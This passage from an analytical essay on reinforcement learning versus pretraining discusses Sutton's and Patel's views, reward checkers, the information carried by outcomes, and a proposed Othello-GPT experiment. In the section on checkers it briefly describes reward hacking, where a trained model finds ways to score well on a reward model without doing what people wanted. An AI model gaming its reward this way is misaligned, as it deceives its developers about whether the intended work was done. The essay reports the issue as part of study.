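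A small experiment in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) fits this explanation. It compared four agents in a simple grid world that seldom gave a reward. The two that started from scratch learned nothing. Of the two pretrained agents, the one with extra actions for "thinking" learned fastest, and the one without them began to learn, but much more slowly.

Pretraining on text isn't always enough for outcome training to work. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes outcome training for agents that have to make several tool calls in a row. With a pretrained model of 4 billion weights, the reward fell almost to zero and stayed there, but it rose steadily when the model had first learned from worked examples. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure in an 8-billion-weight model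 that had to generate models of business processes. Its attempts were so uniformly poor that ranking them produced only noise.

*Where to Look* (2026) is a counterexample. Its agents explore a scene to reach a target viewpoint, and training on whole attempts, without any worked examples, raised one model's score from 0% to 26.2%. The paper attributes this to a reward that counted partial progress, which gave even a nearly random agent a useful signal. This model and the two that failed were all pretrained, so the three results concern demonstrations of a particular task, not what random weights could achieve.

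The evidence suggests that a learner needs human examples when it would almost never earn a reward at first. Sutton could accept this and reply that researchers should look for better rewards. But for a task like proving a theorem, there is no obvious way to reward partial progress by a network that outputs random tokens.

*ZeroHero* (2026), which trained small agents to imitate an expert and then to learn from outcomes, gives mixed support to his worry about getting locked in. In the survival game Crafter, the agents passed the expert reference of 12 achievements per episode after 4 to 6 million steps and ended at 14.3, so copying an expert didn't limit them to the expert's level. In WebShop, the better run finished at 67.2%, below the expert's 70%. Both comparisons use scores recorded during training, which are less reliable than scores from a separate test. On household tasks held out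 for validation, one agent went from solving half to solving 93.3%.

### A prior that hides the right answer

The hospital whose records omit severity shows how human data could do harm. An agent that relies on the records, in which 54.5% of patients recover with treatment and 83% without, treats nobody. If it then learns from outcomes, its forecast for untreated patients falls towards 55%, the true rate when nobody gets treatment, but its forecast for treated patients stays at 54.5% because it never treats anyone. Since 55% is still higher, it goes on treating nobody, although 72.5% of its patients would recover if it treated them all.

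An agent that had never seen the records might do better. If it randomly assigned 50 patients to treatment and another 50 to no treatment, it would see a higher recovery rate among the treated more than nine times in ten.

Outcome training usually avoids this trap because the model samples its attempts, so it sometimes chooses an option it rates as worse. But this works only if the pretrained model gives that option a reasonable probability. Patel's "semantic debate" matters here because a model of doctors and a model of medicine would recommend different treatments. The designers of the training have to know which model they started with, or make sure the agent tries both treatments.

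### What does the checking

Reinforcement learning doesn't supply ground truth by itself. Its rewards are only as good as whatever produces them.

| Checker | What sets the reward | Can it correct a mistake that most people make? |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Which answer people prefer | Only if the raters know better |
| The next token of a text | What somebody wrote | Only if the writer knew better |
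| An answer key | The answer somebody recorded | Only if the key is right |
| A proof checker or program tests | The rules of logic, or what the program does when it runs | Yes, within what the formal statement or the tests cover |
| A simulator | A program's or another model's prediction | Only where the simulator is right |
| A real environment | What happens | Yes, for the actions the agent tries and the results somebody measures |

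Human ratings, like text, record what people say. Doctors in the 1840s would have rated a chatbot higher for blaming cholera on bad air. Developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as rewards. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) warns that these reward models are open to *reward hacking*, in which the trained model finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted.

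The method that paper proposes is an intermediate case. The model reasons before predicting the next token of a text, and its reward depends on whether the prediction matches the corpus. This is nearly a literal version of Patel's remark that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. But if a diarist writes 16 degrees when the room is at 19, the model is rewarded for predicting 16. The target claim therefore applies to this method as fully as to ordinary pretraining.

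Proof checkers and tests are much better, but they mostly check what follows from a set of rules. A model could therefore get excellent ground truth about software and still learn nothing new about whether a treatment works. Sutton made this point when he separated mathematics from the empirical world, and outcome training on code and proofs doesn't answer it. Tests can also miss errors. For example, a function that converts temperatures correctly only above freezing will pass if no test uses a lower temperature.

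Sutton and Javed base their objection to simulators on what they call the "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's summary of their interview, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. This objection clearly applies to training inside another model's predictions, as the Qwen team did. It is weaker when the simulator is an exact copy of the software that the agent will use.

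### Sutton's position in 2026

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that in a June 2026 speech, Sutton described discovery as three steps: produce variations, evaluate them, and keep what works. He said ordinary generative AI produces variations but can't tell which are good, so a valuable new idea "flickers away and is lost". But he also named systems he considers "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

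This is a substantial concession, because Claude Code runs on a language model that learned first from human text. If a pretrained model can become part of a system that discovers things, then Patel is right that pretraining needn't be a dead end. But the evaluation that Sutton described happens while the system is running. A programming agent that runs a test, sees it fail and fixes the bug has checked its work against the computer's response, but its weights stay the same. Outcome training does change the weights, but it happens before release. Sutton wants systems that check their work and update their weights while they are running. His new company, Oak Lab, is working on algorithms that "learn in real time without storing or replaying data", according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models*.

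He made fewer concessions in July. He told a conference in Shanghai that models trained mainly on human data have no goals or reward, and so can't judge their own behaviour, according to the Chinese news report *强化学习之父* (金, 2026). He cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof as evidence that learning from experience works. Two days later, according to 胡, he said that an agent should develop using only its actions, observations and rewards. Both speeches are consistent with the June one if "language model" means a model that only imitates. They apply less well to current commercial models, which developers have also trained on outcomes.

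According to Sequoia Capital's summary, Sutton also said that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has described an agent as having four parts, so he may have meant that language models supply one of them. Either way, his remark implies that language models give further training a substantial starting point.

### Why a few outcomes might be enough

A pass or fail result carries very little information. Patel estimates that a model learns on the order of one bit from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. One bit is the maximum, reached only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, each result carries 0.08 bits on average. Picking out one five-token answer from 10²⁵ possibilities takes about 83 bits, while picking the best of a thousand sensible strategies takes about 10. So most of what a model can do after outcome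 training must have been in place, or nearly in place, before that training started.

Internal representations are a possible explanation. If a pretrained network already tracks the position on a board or the contents of a drawer, outcome training only has to connect that information to the right action. A network that had to learn to track the state from pass/fail results would need far more of them. Vafa and colleagues' Othello network fits this idea, since its earlier training on moves helped it learn to judge which player had more discs. However, it learned this from labelled examples instead of rewards.

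*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the starting weights matter. It compares two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. One gained 4.5 percentage points and the other 0.6. On a different set of attempts, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the difference must come from what the checkpoints had already learned.

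This result complicates the claim that outcome training supplies ground truth. If a model can gain 13.7 points from random rewards, a gain after training on real outcomes isn't enough to show that it learned from those outcomes. As with Che and colleagues' coin flips, researchers need to subtract the gain from random rewards.

It also doesn't show that the weights were useful because they contained a representation of the world. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* suggests that its pretrained model failed because it couldn't write valid tool calls or keep a long interaction coherent. Worked examples may have taught it little more than the right format.

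Othello-GPT would be a good model for testing the explanation. The version trained on random legal games has a board state that can be read from its activations, but no tendency to play well. Researchers could train three copies of it to win against an opponent that moves at random, with a reward of 1 for each win, and compare them. They would leave the first copy intact. In the second, they would delete the directions in the activations that encode which discs are "mine" and "theirs", at every layer and throughout training. In the third, they would delete the same number of random directions in the same way. A program would block illegal moves for all three, so each copy would start by playing roughly at random and winning about half its games.

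If the board representation is why a few outcomes suffice, the copy without it should need many more games than the copy with random deletions to reach, say, a 90% win rate. If the two learn equally fast, pretraining must be helping in some other way. The researchers would also have to keep probing during training, because the network could relearn the representation in directions they hadn't deleted.
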